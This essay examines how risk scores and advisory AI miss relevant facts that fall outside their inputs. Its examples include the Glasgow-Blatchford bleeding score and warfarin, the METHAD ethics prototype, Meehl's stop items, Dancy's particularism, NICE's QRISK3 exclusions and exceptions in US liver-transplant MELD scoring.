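# How advisory AI can notice and flag cases that fall outside its variables

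## What it means for a case to fall outside a tool's variables

An advisory system takes in facts about a case and returns a recommendation or an estimate of risk, which a person can follow or set aside. Some of these systems are very simple. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes an early one from the 1920s, in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point or none on each of 21 factors and used the total to predict who would reoffend on parole. Others are large language models that give advice in conversation. All of them work from a limited set of facts, and in some cases the right answer depends on a fact outside that set. The system will usually still return an answer, and nothing in the answer shows that a relevant fact is missing.

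The Glasgow-Blatchford score shows how this happens. Emergency doctors use it for people with acute bleeding in the gut, to estimate the risk that a patient will need a transfusion or a procedure to stop the bleeding, or will die within 30 days. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) lists its nine variables as blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, systolic blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools, fainting and biological sex. Eight of them add points, sex only changes the haemoglobin ranges used for scoring, and the total runs from 0 to 23. International guidelines prefer it to other such scores, according to *Acute upper and lower gastrointestinal bleeding management in older people* (Menichelli, Gazzaniga and colleagues, 2024), and a patient who scores 0 or 1 can generally go home.

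Blood-thinning drugs are not among the nine variables. Anticoagulants such as warfarin raise the risk of bleeding, and Menichelli and colleagues advise doctors to review a patient's medication carefully on admission. But if two men have each vomited a little blood, and both have a haemoglobin of 135 grams per litre, normal urea, blood pressure and pulse, and none of the other markers, both score 0, even if one of them takes warfarin every day.

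A system's *input schema* is the set of variables it takes in and uses. A *fixed-form tool*, such as this score, uses only a set list of variables. An *omitted variable* is a fact that is relevant to the right answer but missing from the input schema, and an *exception* is a case in which an omitted variable changes the right answer. The man on warfarin is a possible exception. Whether he is one depends on how much the drug changes his prospects once the nine readings are known, which is not obvious.

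### Unusual values, blank fields and absent fields

It is easy to confuse an omitted variable with two more familiar problems, an unusual value and a blank field.

Suppose a patient's urea is 60 millimoles per litre, which is very high. The points table in *Discharge of patients with an acute upper gastrointestinal bleed* (Banister, Spiking and Ayaru, 2018) gives six points to any urea above 25, so a urea of 60 scores the same as a urea of 26. That may or may not do harm, but the value is recorded, so software can compare it with the range of values in the data behind the score.

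If the laboratory has not yet returned the haemoglobin result, the web calculator in MDCalc's *Glasgow-Blatchford Bleeding Score (GBS)* displays a message to fill out the required fields instead of a score. Finding this kind of gap requires only a check that every field is filled in.

The form has no box for warfarin, so it is complete without it. The values are ordinary and the score is 0. This patient would pass both a range check and a completeness check. Staff can follow up a missing blood test because its box is empty, but nothing on the form prompts them to ask about warfarin.

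### Why the recorded inputs cannot reveal the missing fact

Alur and colleagues write the situation as an equation:

Y = f(X, U) + ε

Y is the outcome, X is everything the tool reads, U is whatever else affects the outcome, and ε is noise that averages to zero. The function f is unknown. The tool reads X but not U, so its output is some function g(X).

If two cases have the same X but different U, g receives identical inputs and so gives identical outputs. This holds for every possible g, including a much larger neural network with unlimited training data. It also holds for an alarm that someone adds to the tool later, if the alarm reads only X. Adding randomness would not help, since both cases would have the same chance of setting off the alarm.

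For patients with inputs x, the best prediction g can return is the average of f(x, u) over the possible values of u, weighted by the probability of each value among those patients. Recht reaches the same conclusion from decision theory. When people are grouped by their recorded data, the most accurate rule gives each group a single prediction. Such a rule averages over facts like the broken leg that keeps a regular cinema-goer at home in the psychologist Paul Meehl's well-known example.

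Two cases rarely have exactly the same inputs unless those inputs come from a short form. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) starts with two patients who have identical chest X-rays, only one of whom has a collapsed lung. A physician who can tell them apart must have information that the X-ray lacks. The paper then uses a looser definition, under which cases can be indistinguishable even if their inputs differ. A set of cases is indistinguishable relative to a class of models if, within the set, every model's predictions have almost no correlation with the outcome. (Formally, the covariance between prediction and outcome stays below a small number α.)

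Under the looser definition, an expert who outperforms the models within such a set may be using a fact outside X, or something in X that this class of models cannot detect. A better model can close the gap only in the second case. The two cases can look alike from the outside, and some complaints about missing information are probably about weak models instead.

A detector for exceptions therefore needs another source of information, V, that is related to U even among cases with the same X. V could be an answer to a question, a free-text note, or an experienced doctor's disagreement with the score.

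Failing that, U may leave traces in X. A drug that makes bleeding worse tends to lower haemoglobin and blood pressure, which are both inputs to the score. In *Comparative Evaluation of A4C, CHAMPS, and CAGIB Scores for Risk Stratification*, a study of 57 dialysis patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, the 14 on anticoagulant treatment had a mean Glasgow-Blatchford score of 14.6, against 11.4 for those who received only heparin during dialysis. A program given only the scores could predict better than chance who was taking the drugs, but it would make the same prediction for any two patients with the same score. Traces also make the problem smaller, because the score already includes whatever part of the drug's effect shows up in the readings, and only the rest can make a patient an exception.

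### A thousand identical patients

All the numbers in this example are invented. A thousand patients have identical inputs, and 5% of them will have a bad outcome. Fifty of the thousand take blood thinners, and their risk is 40%. That accounts for 20 of the 50 expected bad outcomes and leaves 30 among the other 950 patients, a risk of 3.2%.

| Group (invented figures) | Patients | Expected bad outcomes | True risk | Risk the tool gives |
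|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking blood thinners | 50 | 20 | 40% | 5% |
| Not taking them | 950 | 30 | 3.2% | 5% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 5% |

The tool is calibrated for the group, meaning that 5% of the patients it rates at 5% risk have a bad outcome. But it underestimates the risk for the 50 patients, whose actual risk is 40%, eight times the tool's estimate. If the hospital sends home everyone rated below 10%, all 1,000 go home, and these 50 patients, one twentieth of the group, have two fifths of the bad outcomes.

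This barely shows up in overall accuracy, measured as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where a bad outcome counts as 1 and any other as 0. Forecasting 5% for everyone gives an error of 0.0475, and forecasting each group's true risk lowers it to 0.0411. A developer who compared two models on that figure could reasonably decide that the medication list was not worth another field on the form.

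An alarm that reads the same inputs as the tool cannot distinguish among the 1,000 patients. The alarm's output is a *flag*, a statement that a case may be an exception, with the reason. A *false flag* is a flag on a case that the input schema handles correctly. Flagging everyone produces 950 false flags, while flagging no one misses the 50 patients who take the drug. If the alarm flags patients at random, about one flag in twenty will be for someone who takes the drug.

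The 5% figure also depends on how many of the patients take blood thinners. *Characteristics, Risk Stratification, and Outcomes of Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (Eid, Naguib and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 of 2,000 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding at an Egyptian hospital were on antithrombotic drugs, which include both anticoagulants and antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin. Menichelli and colleagues cite a report in which about half of the patients with upper gastrointestinal bleeding took such drugs. If half of the invented patients took blood thinners and the two risks stayed the same, the risk for the whole group would be about 22%. A tool that still gave 5% would be wrong for the group as well as for individuals, even though every recorded input would look the same as before.

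It is uncertain how closely real blood thinners resemble the invented ones. *Impact of INR monitoring, reversal agent use, heparin bridging, and anticoagulant interruption* compares 314 patients, made up of anticoagulant users and matched non-users, and reports no significant difference in transfusion, endoscopic treatment or rebleeding. In a study by Eid and colleagues of 89 patients on antithrombotic drugs, the Glasgow-Blatchford score still separated those who bled again from those who did not, with an area under the curve of 0.764 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

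The second result is less reassuring than it looks. The area under the curve measures only whether patients who bled again tended to have higher scores than patients who did not. If a drug quadrupled everyone's risk, the ordering could stay the same while every risk estimate was far too low. The study also had no patients off the drugs for comparison. Still, 40% is probably much too high for real patients with low scores. The same arithmetic applies to a smaller gap, though at some point the gap becomes too small to be worth attention.

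### When the forecast is right and the advice is wrong

In the thousand-patient example, the missing fact changes the prediction. This is a *factual omission*. In a *moral omission*, the missing fact doesn't change the prediction but does change what one ought to do.

The London hospitals that Banister and colleagues studied had a mild version of this problem. Their protocol was to discharge patients with a score of 0 or 1 unless there was another reason to admit them, which let doctors act on facts outside the score. Of 146 such patients, none needed a transfusion or a procedure to stop bleeding, and none died within 30 days, so the score's forecast was right for all of them. Doctors still admitted 43. Nine had electrolyte imbalances, four had sepsis, and five stayed for social reasons. Seven had no recorded reason, and the researchers thought they could have gone home. A patient who has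 nobody at home to look after them is no more likely to bleed, but discharge may still be the wrong advice.

A hypothetical case shows how a tool can miss a morally relevant fact. A hospital's clinical-ethics form records a patient's capacity to decide, prognosis, and stated wishes. A woman of 68 needs an operation on an infected leg. She has full capacity, will probably recover with the operation and die without it, and says she does not want it. Based on those entries, the advice is to respect her refusal, and most ethicists would agree. But the form has no place to record that her son told her at length the evening before that the family could not cope with her after the operation and that she should refuse it.

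The pressure does not change her prognosis, but it means the staff should talk to her alone before they act on her refusal. If a second woman has the same three entries but no son pressuring her, the staff should respect her refusal without further delay. The argument about X and U also applies here, with the right course of action in place of the outcome. The tool gives both women the same advice because their entries are the same, and for one of them that advice is wrong.

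This omission may be partly factual, because the entry for stated wishes stands in for what the woman actually wants, and pressure makes it a poor measure of that. In practice, the two kinds of omission will often occur together. But even a doctor who was sure she would have refused anyway might think the staff owed her a conversation without her son in the room.

The distinction matters most when researchers look for evidence of mistakes. If blood thinners raise the risk, some of the patients sent home come back bleeding, and a researcher can find them in the records. If the woman refuses the operation and dies, her death is what everyone expected from the form, so nothing in the outcome data marks her case as a mistake.

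### A real ethics adviser with twenty inputs

Fixed-form tools for moral advice exist, at least as prototypes. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presents METHAD, which the team built to advise on whether to go ahead with a medical intervention. METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network in which every node stands for something a person can name, such as decisional capacity or the principle of autonomy. Each node adds up the weighted values of the nodes that feed it and maps the sum to a value from 0 to 1. The network repeats this until the values settle, and an output node then gives the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour). The team set the weights using 69 cases, mostly from published collections, and METHAD agreed with the textbooks and the team's ethicists on 75% of the cases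 held back for testing.

METHAD takes twenty inputs per case. Those that Meier and colleagues describe include the likely gain or loss in life expectancy and quality of life, the patient's willingness to take risks, whether the patient is of age, capacity on a four-step scale, how well an advance directive fits the present decision, and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes. None of the inputs they describe records whether a relative has pressured the patient. The woman with the infected leg would be entered as a competent adult who refuses a beneficial treatment. In the team's example of such a patient, METHAD recommends against intervening.

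Refusals by competent patients gave the developers trouble for a different reason. At first METHAD leaned towards treating these patients against their will, with outputs 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answers. The team reduced the error by adding training cases in which autonomy was decisive. This worked because capacity and the patient's preference were already inputs, and only their weights were wrong. More cases would not enable METHAD to account for pressure on a patient, because a pressured refusal and a free one would have identical inputs but different correct answers. Training would produce an output somewhere between the two.

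Meier and colleagues warn that without an input for lost quality of life, METHAD would have learned to recommend any treatment that prolonged life enough, even if it caused excruciating pain. They expect that only larger clinical trials will show whether it needs further inputs. They deliberately left out the fair distribution of resources, because countries and theories of justice disagree too much about it, and they leave questions of cost to the user. Adding a field for everything would not solve the problem, because a form with too many complicated entries loses much of its advantage over a discussion among people.

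### Language-model advisers

A *language-model adviser* gives advice from free text or conversation, with or without a form. It has no fixed list of variables. If a daughter types that her father takes warfarin, the model can use that fact. Recht observes that the range of machine-readable data keeps growing and that language models can now process detailed health records.

The argument about X and U still applies. X is now all the text the model receives, and U is everything else. Two daughters who type the same message about two different fathers will get the same advice, apart from random variation in the wording.

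What gets into the text depends mostly on the user, and people leave out what they do not realise is relevant and what reflects badly on them. A son who asks for advice about his mother's refusal, for example, is unlikely to say much about his own part in it. Records do not reliably supply the missing information. Alur and colleagues point out that a patient's use of anticoagulants may not appear in the electronic health record, for instance if the patient has had little contact with the health system.

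The prompt can further narrow the information a language model uses. Suppose a hospital instructs a model to extract the nine Glasgow-Blatchford characteristics from a doctor's note and report the score. If the note mentions warfarin, the extraction step drops it, so the model works like a fixed-form tool.

A model can also receive a fact but ignore it in its answer because it does not treat the fact as relevant. This is not an omitted variable, since the input contains it, but the patient is no better off. The remedy is different because training or a better prompt may fix a model that overlooks a fact, but neither can supply a fact that nobody typed.

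A language model does have an advantage in general knowledge. Its training text contains a lot about what matters for a bleeding patient, so it can bring up blood thinners before anyone mentions them. But it cannot tell from identical messages which father takes warfarin. In the equation's terms, the model has some information about f, enough to identify which question to ask, but it lacks the value of U.

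### What a system can do besides answer

Researchers have developed several techniques for systems that should not answer every case with the same confidence. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* scores how much an input differs from the training data. In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its estimated confidence passes a threshold, and its *coverage* is the share of cases it answers. *Abstention* means declining to give the requested answer, whether or not the system asks for more information. An *override* occurs when a person departs from a tool's recommendation.

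OOD detection and selective prediction can't distinguish among the thousand identical patients any better than the score can if they use the same inputs. The 50 on blood thinners look as typical as the other 950, and the tool's confidence is the same for all of them. Abstaining and asking each patient about medication would separate the two groups with one question, provided that someone had thought to include it.

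## Deciding in advance which missing facts count

A hospital cannot ask every bleeding patient about everything, so someone has to decide beforehand which missing facts to ask about. Meehl set a high standard in the 1957 essay "When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?". If a formula gives a probability of 0.90 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg, no sensible person would keep the 0.90 estimate.

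The formula has no term for broken legs because they are rare. If one person in 2,000 has a leg in plaster on a given evening (an invented figure), a researcher who builds the formula from 500 people has a 78% chance of including nobody in plaster. Without any such cases, the researcher cannot estimate the effect of a broken leg. Blood thinners are much more common. At the Egyptian hospital, one patient in twenty took antithrombotic drugs, so a developer with a few thousand records could measure their effect and add a field if the effect is large enough.

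Meehl gave four marks of a fact that justifies setting a formula aside:

- The fact is objective. Anyone who takes the trouble can find out whether the leg is broken.
- Its effect is close to certain, and people of all kinds can attest to it from long experience.
- The effect does not depend on the other variables. A fracture immobilises a young historian as surely as an old chemist.
- The prediction needs no doubtful theory.

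Meehl thought clinicians should overrule a formula when the facts are as clear as a broken leg, but otherwise very seldom.

### Blood thinners and the pressed refusal

Warfarin has two of the four marks. A doctor can usually confirm from a medication list or a blood test that a patient takes it, and ordinary pharmacology explains its effect. But the matched comparison of anticoagulant users and non-users suggests that warfarin's effect on the outcomes the Glasgow-Blatchford score predicts is far from certain.

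The effect also depends on the dose, the patient's other drugs and the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. The usual target INR on warfarin is 2 to 3. A bleeding man with an INR of 9 is close to a broken-leg case, but a man with a steady INR of 2.2 is not.

The case of the woman whose son pressed her to refuse an operation fits the marks less well. Staff can establish that the son spoke to her, but they have to judge whether he pressed her or told her honestly how the family was placed. Nearly everyone agrees that coercion undermines consent, but people disagree about where persuasion becomes coercion, and there is no count of outcomes to settle it. How much the conversation matters depends heavily on other facts, such as whether she relies on her son for daily care and whether she has refused similar operations before. It also depends on theory, because some philosophers hold that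 sparing one's family is a good reason of one's own for refusing treatment.

Some moral facts do meet the standard. If the signature on an advance directive turns out to be forged, it's clear without a theory of autonomy that the directive should no longer be relied on. But many facts that matter in ethics consultations are more like the son's conversation, and a system that flagged only facts meeting the standard would miss them.

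The way out is to notice what Meehl's standard is for. It governs when to replace the formula's answer with another one. Asking a question commits nobody to a different answer and costs much less, so it needs weaker grounds. A question is worth asking when

p × h > c

where p is the chance that the reply will change the advice for the better, h is the harm this avoids, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose that one patient in twenty takes a blood thinner, and that knowing this prevents a bad outcome for one in ten of them. The hospital then prevents one bad outcome for every 200 patients it asks. At ten seconds a question, that is about 33 minutes of staff time. These numbers are invented too, but they could be wrong by a factor of ten and the question would still be cheap. A private conversation with the woman takes longer, and her life may depend on it.

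### Changing one fact at a time

When the omission is factual, the missing fact counts if it would change the advice. Suppose a hospital sends home everyone with a risk below 10%. A missing drug that raises a patient's risk from 5% to 8% makes the forecast wrong but doesn't change the advice, while one that raises it to 12% does change the advice.

Omitting a morally relevant fact does not change the forecast, so finding such facts requires a different test. The test compares two versions of a case that differ in only one fact and checks whether the verdict or its justification changes. Suppose a mother refuses after her son visits. In one version, he talks about the garden. In the other, he tells her that the family cannot cope and that she should refuse. If ethicists would respect her refusal at once in the first version but would want to see her alone first in the second, the conversation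 is morally relevant in this case.

The justification matters because two cases can have the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose the woman also signed a directive five years ago refusing any surgery on her legs. Ethicists might then respect her refusal in both versions. They can rely on what she says today in the version where the son talked about the garden, but they have to rely on the directive in the one where he pressed her. If a lawyer then finds the directive invalid, their case for respecting the refusal weakens. A fact that changes only the justification does not make a case an exception, since the right answer stays the same. It is still worth recording, because a small change in another fact could make it decisive.

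Holding everything else fixed is hard, because readers who learn that the son pressed his mother will probably also imagine a home where nobody wants to look after her, and they may be reacting to that. A careful version of the test describes the home in the same words in both versions of the case. It also includes a control, such as moving the son's visit from Monday to Tuesday. If verdicts shift as much for the day of the week as for the pressure, the test is picking up noise. Showing each ethicist only one version prevents them from adjusting one answer to fit the other.

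The result can be no better than the ethicists' judgment. If half of them change their verdict and half do not, the developer has learned that ethicists disagree about whether the fact matters. That is a reason to show the fact to a person rather than build either answer into a tool.

### What the rule-maker would have wanted

Aristotle described the general problem in Book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws are general, but on some matters no general statement is always right. Lawmakers therefore write for the usual case, knowing that the result will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes these errors to the variety of human affairs and doesn't blame the law or the lawmakers. Equity corrects the errors. When the general wording handles a case badly, a judge should decide it as the lawmaker would have if they had considered it. Aristotle compares this to the lead rule used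 by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

A developer can likewise ask whether a form's designers would have included a missing fact if they had thought of it. METHAD's designers would probably have included pressure from relatives, because the clinical-ethics adviser's entries for capacity and the patient's preference exist to protect the patient's own choice. They left out the fair distribution of resources on purpose, so someone who flags a case because another patient needs the bed more is disagreeing with the design. That disagreement may be reasonable, but it belongs in a discussion of what the tool is for, not in a flag on one patient's case.

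Equity works less well when the designers had no single purpose, or when nobody can say what their purpose was. It also assumes, as Aristotle did, that a sound rule has only occasional exceptions. Some philosophers think that ethical cases vary much more than this.

### Facts that count both ways

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends one such view, particularism, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Its core is the *holism of reasons*, the claim that a feature can be a reason for something in one case but may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. It is usually kind to wipe the sweat from someone's brow,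 but a torturer's sweat gives nobody a reason to wipe his.

Under holism, a fact that makes no difference in one pair of cases may still make a difference against another background, so a developer should repeat the comparison with several patients before dropping a fact. Dancy criticises a different test, which counts a feature as relevant if it would settle the matter were it the only relevant feature present. Every feature passes that test, so it cannot identify which ones are relevant. Dancy compares it to measuring one footballer's contribution by imagining the match with no other players on the field. Changing one fact while keeping the rest avoids this problem, though each result holds only for the background facts used in that comparison.

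Holism also makes trouble for tools that add up points. In a weighted sum, each input pushes the total in the same direction every time. Suppose a developer adds pressure to an ethics form as one more weighted entry, so that the case for withholding an operation is

w·r − v·p

Here r is 1 if the patient refuses and 0 otherwise, p is 1 if a relative has pressed her to refuse, and w and v are positive weights. For a patient who has not refused (r = 0) but whose son has been at her bedside (p = 1), the formula gives −v. It counts the son's behaviour as a reason to operate, which makes no sense. A better formula is

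w·r·(1 − p)

in which pressure cancels the weight of the refusal and does nothing when there is no refusal. (Cancelling it completely is too crude, since a pressed refusal still counts for something, but the structure is right.)

Dancy makes the same distinction in words, using the example of a promise. My promise is a reason to act. The fact that nobody forced me to make it is an *enabling condition*. Without it, the promise would not be a reason at all, but it is not a further reason itself. In the same way, the woman's refusal is a reason only if she was free from pressure. Enabling conditions also explain why Meehl's third mark fits moral facts so badly, since they matter only through their effect on other facts.

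Holism alone does not rule out a complete, finite list of facts, because a finite set of facts could affect one another in complicated ways. Ruling it out requires the further claim that endlessly many circumstances can cancel or reverse a reason. Dancy argues for something close to this by considering what happens when an opponent tries to finish the list. A promise is a reason to do what was promised, unless the act is immoral or someone extracted the promise by force. Each revised list is open to another counterexample, with no obvious place to stop.

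Generalists, who think moral thought depends on principles, have two main replies. One is to keep revising the principles to handle counterexamples. Dancy concedes that critics may eventually run out of counterexamples, but says the result will be a long set of conditions that guarantees the conclusion, only part of which is the reason for it. The other reply is that only derived reasons vary, while the deeper reasons they depend on always count the same way. For example, if my son expects me in London today, that is sometimes a reason to go and sometimes not, depending on a deeper reason such as the duty to keep promises. Other generalists treat the virtues as the reasons that don't vary, so that an act's being honest or just always counts in its favour.

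Brad Hooker, a critic of particularism, doubts that the distinction between reasons and enabling conditions is needed, and argues that particularism would not follow from it in any case. The formula above gives some support to his second point, since a fixed rule can easily represent an enabling condition once pressure is on the form. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Dancy's 2004 book, *Ethics without Principles*, also argues for principles on practical grounds, because it is easier to predict what follows from a set of principles than from a set of particular reasons. Patients and staff have an interest in predicting a hospital's advice.

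The generalist may be right in theory, but that doesn't much help someone building a tool. METHAD's twenty inputs form 190 pairs, any of which might interact, and its designers set the weights with 69 cases. Even if a complete list of moral facts and interactions exists, 69 cases are too few to fit it.

The two sides are closer on how to use experience. Dancy accepts that a feature that mattered in past cases might well matter again, and so is worth checking, but he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that it must. A particularist can therefore use a list of facts that mattered in earlier cases to decide what to check in a new one, even if the list can't show whether those facts matter there.

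### Writing the limits down

Developers can at least list the exceptions people already know about. Meehl used the term *stop item* for an entry that means the user should stop and look at the case before relying on the score, whatever the total. Some medical guidelines in effect contain stop items.

NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* (2023) has a well-developed set. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends a calculator called QRISK3 to estimate the chance that a person aged 25 to 84 will develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. Doctors offer statins at an estimated risk of 10% or more. The guideline then names people for whom they should not use a risk calculator at all:

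- people with type 1 diabetes
- people with reduced kidney function (an estimated filtration rate below 60) or albumin in the urine
- people with familial hypercholesterolaemia or another inherited disorder of blood fats.

NICE already treats all of these people as being at high risk, so a calculator can only do harm, by returning a reassuring number for someone who needs treatment anyway. A calculator can be unsuitable even when it includes the relevant variable. QRISK3 has an entry for type 1 diabetes, but NICE still tells doctors not to use the calculator for patients with the condition.

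For other groups, NICE allows the calculation but warns that the result may be too low. These groups include people treated for HIV, people who already take medicines for cardiovascular risk factors, people who have recently stopped smoking, people on drugs that disturb blood fats, and people with severe mental illness or autoimmune disorders. The doctor knows the direction of the error but not its size, so a result of 8% for a man on HIV treatment should be read as 8% or more, and the doctor has to judge whether his true risk passes the 10% threshold. NICE allows a statin below the threshold if the person may be at high risk, for example because of risk factors that QRISK3 does not cover.

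Whether a fact is missing also depends on the version of the tool. QRISK3 takes account of corticosteroids, atypical antipsychotics, lupus, migraine, severe mental illness and erectile dysfunction, which the older QRISK2 did not. But NICE accepts that some practices may have to keep using QRISK2 until their software changes, so the same patient can be an exception at one practice and an ordinary case at another. Adding a field doesn't always solve the problem either. Severe mental illness is an input to QRISK3 but is still on the list of conditions for which a calculator may underestimate risk.

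According to its *Update information* (2023), NICE removed the reference to the online QRISK3 calculator from the guideline in October 2025 because professionals should not use that version for direct patient care. A doctor who runs QRISK3 inside the patient's record may never open the guideline, so the warning about HIV treatment needs to appear beside the score. Software can show it there whenever the record contains the relevant diagnosis or prescription, even if the calculator does not use that information.

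NICE's warning list also comes with the words "including but not limited to", and the London hospitals' protocol for bleeding patients similarly allowed other reasons to admit. This wording allows for facts that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't prompt anyone to look for them. The named groups are meant to do that, so a good set of limits probably needs both named groups and open wording.

### A score with official exceptions

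Liver allocation in the United States shows what happens when a large system relies on written exceptions for decades. Patients who need a transplant far outnumber the available livers, so a score ranks them, with higher scores meaning greater urgency. The score is called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), and children under 12 have a version called PELD. *Updates to National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Guidance* (McDermott, 2025) explains that both scores come mainly from laboratory values and reflect the probability that a patient will die on the waiting list within 90 days.

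The MELD score works badly for some diseases. A patient with a small liver cancer may have a low score because the liver still functions quite well, while the tumour, which the laboratory values don't measure, grows too large for a transplant to help. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, handles such cases through exceptions that replace the calculated score with a higher one.

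UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) lists the nine diagnoses that qualify for a standard exception under the policy in effect since 10 December 2025: cystic fibrosis, familial amyloid polyneuropathy, hepatic artery thrombosis, hepatocellular carcinoma (the most common liver cancer), hepatopulmonary syndrome, hilar cholangiocarcinoma, metabolic disease, portopulmonary hypertension and primary hyperoxaluria. Patients who meet the detailed criteria for one of these are approved automatically. For anyone else, the transplant programme can submit a written case to the National Liver Review Board, which replaced separate regional boards in May 2019.

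The criteria for liver cancer show how far the OPTN has gone to make an exception objective. OPTN's *Updates to National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Guidance* (2025) requires either one tumour of 2 to 5 centimetres or two or three tumours of 1 to 3 centimetres each, together with a blood level of the tumour marker alpha-fetoprotein no higher than 1,000 nanograms per millilitre. Larger tumours can qualify if treatment shrinks them. The system also checks after a transplant whether the fact behind the exception was true, by having pathologists examine the removed liver. If more than 10% of a programme's reports in a year show no sign of the cancer or of treatment for it, a national committee reviews that programme's evidence.

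The size of the exception also follows a rule. An adult with liver cancer keeps the calculated score at first, then after the first extension of the exception receives a score three points below the median MELD at transplant. That median comes from recent transplants within 150 nautical miles of the donor's hospital. If it is 28, the patient's score for that donor's liver is 25, but the score may differ for a liver from another hospital. The medians change as practice changes. OPTN's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026) gave every donor hospital a new value and kept the national figure for PELD at 31.

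Until 2025, only five of the diagnoses in the board's guidance for adults had a recommended score. The guidance in force since 1 July 2025 recommends one for every diagnosis, usually three points below the median, or the median for more severe disease. It also replaces loose descriptions with countable facts, which is Meehl's first mark. For a patient whose failing liver causes fluid to collect around the lungs, the programme must document that staff drained at least a litre on four occasions within four to six weeks.

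### When exceptions are too generous

Massie, Caffo and colleagues followed 88,981 adult candidates from 2002 to 2010 in *MELD Exceptions and Rates of Waiting List Outcomes* (2011). Between 2002 and 2008, the share with a liver-cancer exception rose from 10.5% to 15.5%, and the share with any other exception rose from 7.0% to 13.5%. Practice varied greatly among the local organisations that procure organs, with the proportion of candidates who had exceptions for conditions other than liver cancer ranging from zero to 13.1%. Differences in disease may explain part of that range but are unlikely to explain all of it.

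From April 2005, patients with exceptions also did better than patients who had the same priority without one. Their odds of dying on the waiting list were 0.47 times as high for liver cancer and 0.43 times as high for other exceptions, and their odds of getting a transplant were 1.65 and 1.33 times as high. If exceptions had been the right size, patients with equal priority should have faced roughly equal risk.

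The gap is far larger among children. *The Accuracy of Nonstandardized MELD/PELD Score Exceptions* (2023), in the journal *Transplantation*, covers 2,026 children with chronic liver failure who joined the waiting list between June 2016 and September 2021. Of these, 403 (19.9%) received a non-standard exception within a week of listing, and 1,182 (58.3%) received one before they left the list. At the same score, children ranked by their laboratory score had a risk of dying before transplant 8.69 times as high as children ranked through an exception (95% confidence interval 4.71 to 16.03).

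Two children can both have a score of 30, one from blood tests alone and the other from a blood-test score of 15 raised by a letter from the transplant programme. The allocation system treats them as equally urgent, but on these figures the first is in much greater danger. The researchers also measured how well each score ranked the children by risk, using a concordance index on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The laboratory score reached 0.843 and the score after exceptions only 0.763, so the letters made the ranking worse.

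The same pattern is weaker in adults. Ahn, Kwong and colleagues (2024), in *Association of Non-Standardized MELD Score Exceptions with Waitlist Mortality*, studied 60,322 adult candidates, 17.0% of whom received a non-standard exception at least once. Exceptions raised these patients' average score from 11.9 to 23.9. Among patients with the same laboratory score, each extra point from an exception was associated with a 2% lower risk of death before transplant. Over twelve points, that compounds to about a fifth lower risk, whereas justified exceptions ought to be associated with higher risk. The concordance index was 0.889 for the laboratory score and fell to 0.857 for the score with exceptions.

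The doctors may have been right despite these results. Both studies count deaths, but a child may need a liver soon for other reasons, such as failure to grow. A timely transplant may also take a patient off the list just before the risk of death rises, so the death that justified the exception never appears in the data. The conference abstract *Increased Waitlist Death and Removal in Pediatric Liver Transplant Recipients* (2016) found more deaths and removals among children whose requests the regional boards had refused, so some of the requests did concern children in real danger.

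Children also compete with adults for some livers. In *Accuracy of the Pediatric End-stage Liver Disease Score in Estimating Pretransplant Mortality*, Chang, Bryce and colleagues took the widespread reliance on exceptions as a sign that PELD and MELD might not be comparable. If PELD understates the danger to children in general, a doctor who asks for more points is correcting a real fault. But that correction helps only the children whose doctors ask, and moves them ahead of other children whose scores have the same fault, whereas changing the formula would treat them all alike.

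The overcorrection also varies by diagnosis and region. *Waitlist Outcomes for Exception and Non-exception Liver Transplant Candidates*, by Ishaque, Beckett and colleagues in *Transplantation*, covered 23,686 adult candidates in the two years from February 2020, when the OPTN began to base exception scores on the median within 250 nautical miles of the patient's transplant centre. Liver-cancer patients now had about the same risk of dying on the list as patients without exceptions (a ratio of 1.03). Patients with lung complications of cirrhosis had 1.70 times the risk, and patients with cholangiocarcinoma, a cancer of the bile ducts, had 2.04 times, so the exceptions for these two groups were too small. *Regional Variation in Appropriateness of Non-Hepatocellular Carcinoma Model for End-Stage Liver Disease* (2020) found that exceptions for conditions other than liver cancer were appropriate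 for the country as a whole, but in 4 of 11 regions the patients who held them had no significantly higher risk of dropping off the list than others with the same laboratory score.

So a missing fact can be relevant even when the adjustment for it is far too large. A tumour clearly matters to a patient whose blood tests look good, so it would pass the relevance test, but passing doesn't show whether the tumour is worth three points or thirteen. Developers who add an exception have to estimate the size of the adjustment separately and check that estimate against what happens to patients.

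Transplant programmes also have an incentive to seek exceptions for their own patients. Dancy grants that special pleading is a worry for anyone who judges without principles, because a person can always find some difference between their own case and a plain duty. A programme can nearly always find something about its patient that the score leaves out, and nobody writes a letter for the patients at other hospitals who move down the list as a result. An unnecessary liver exception can lead to another patient's death, which is far more serious than the few seconds lost to an unnecessary question about warfarin.

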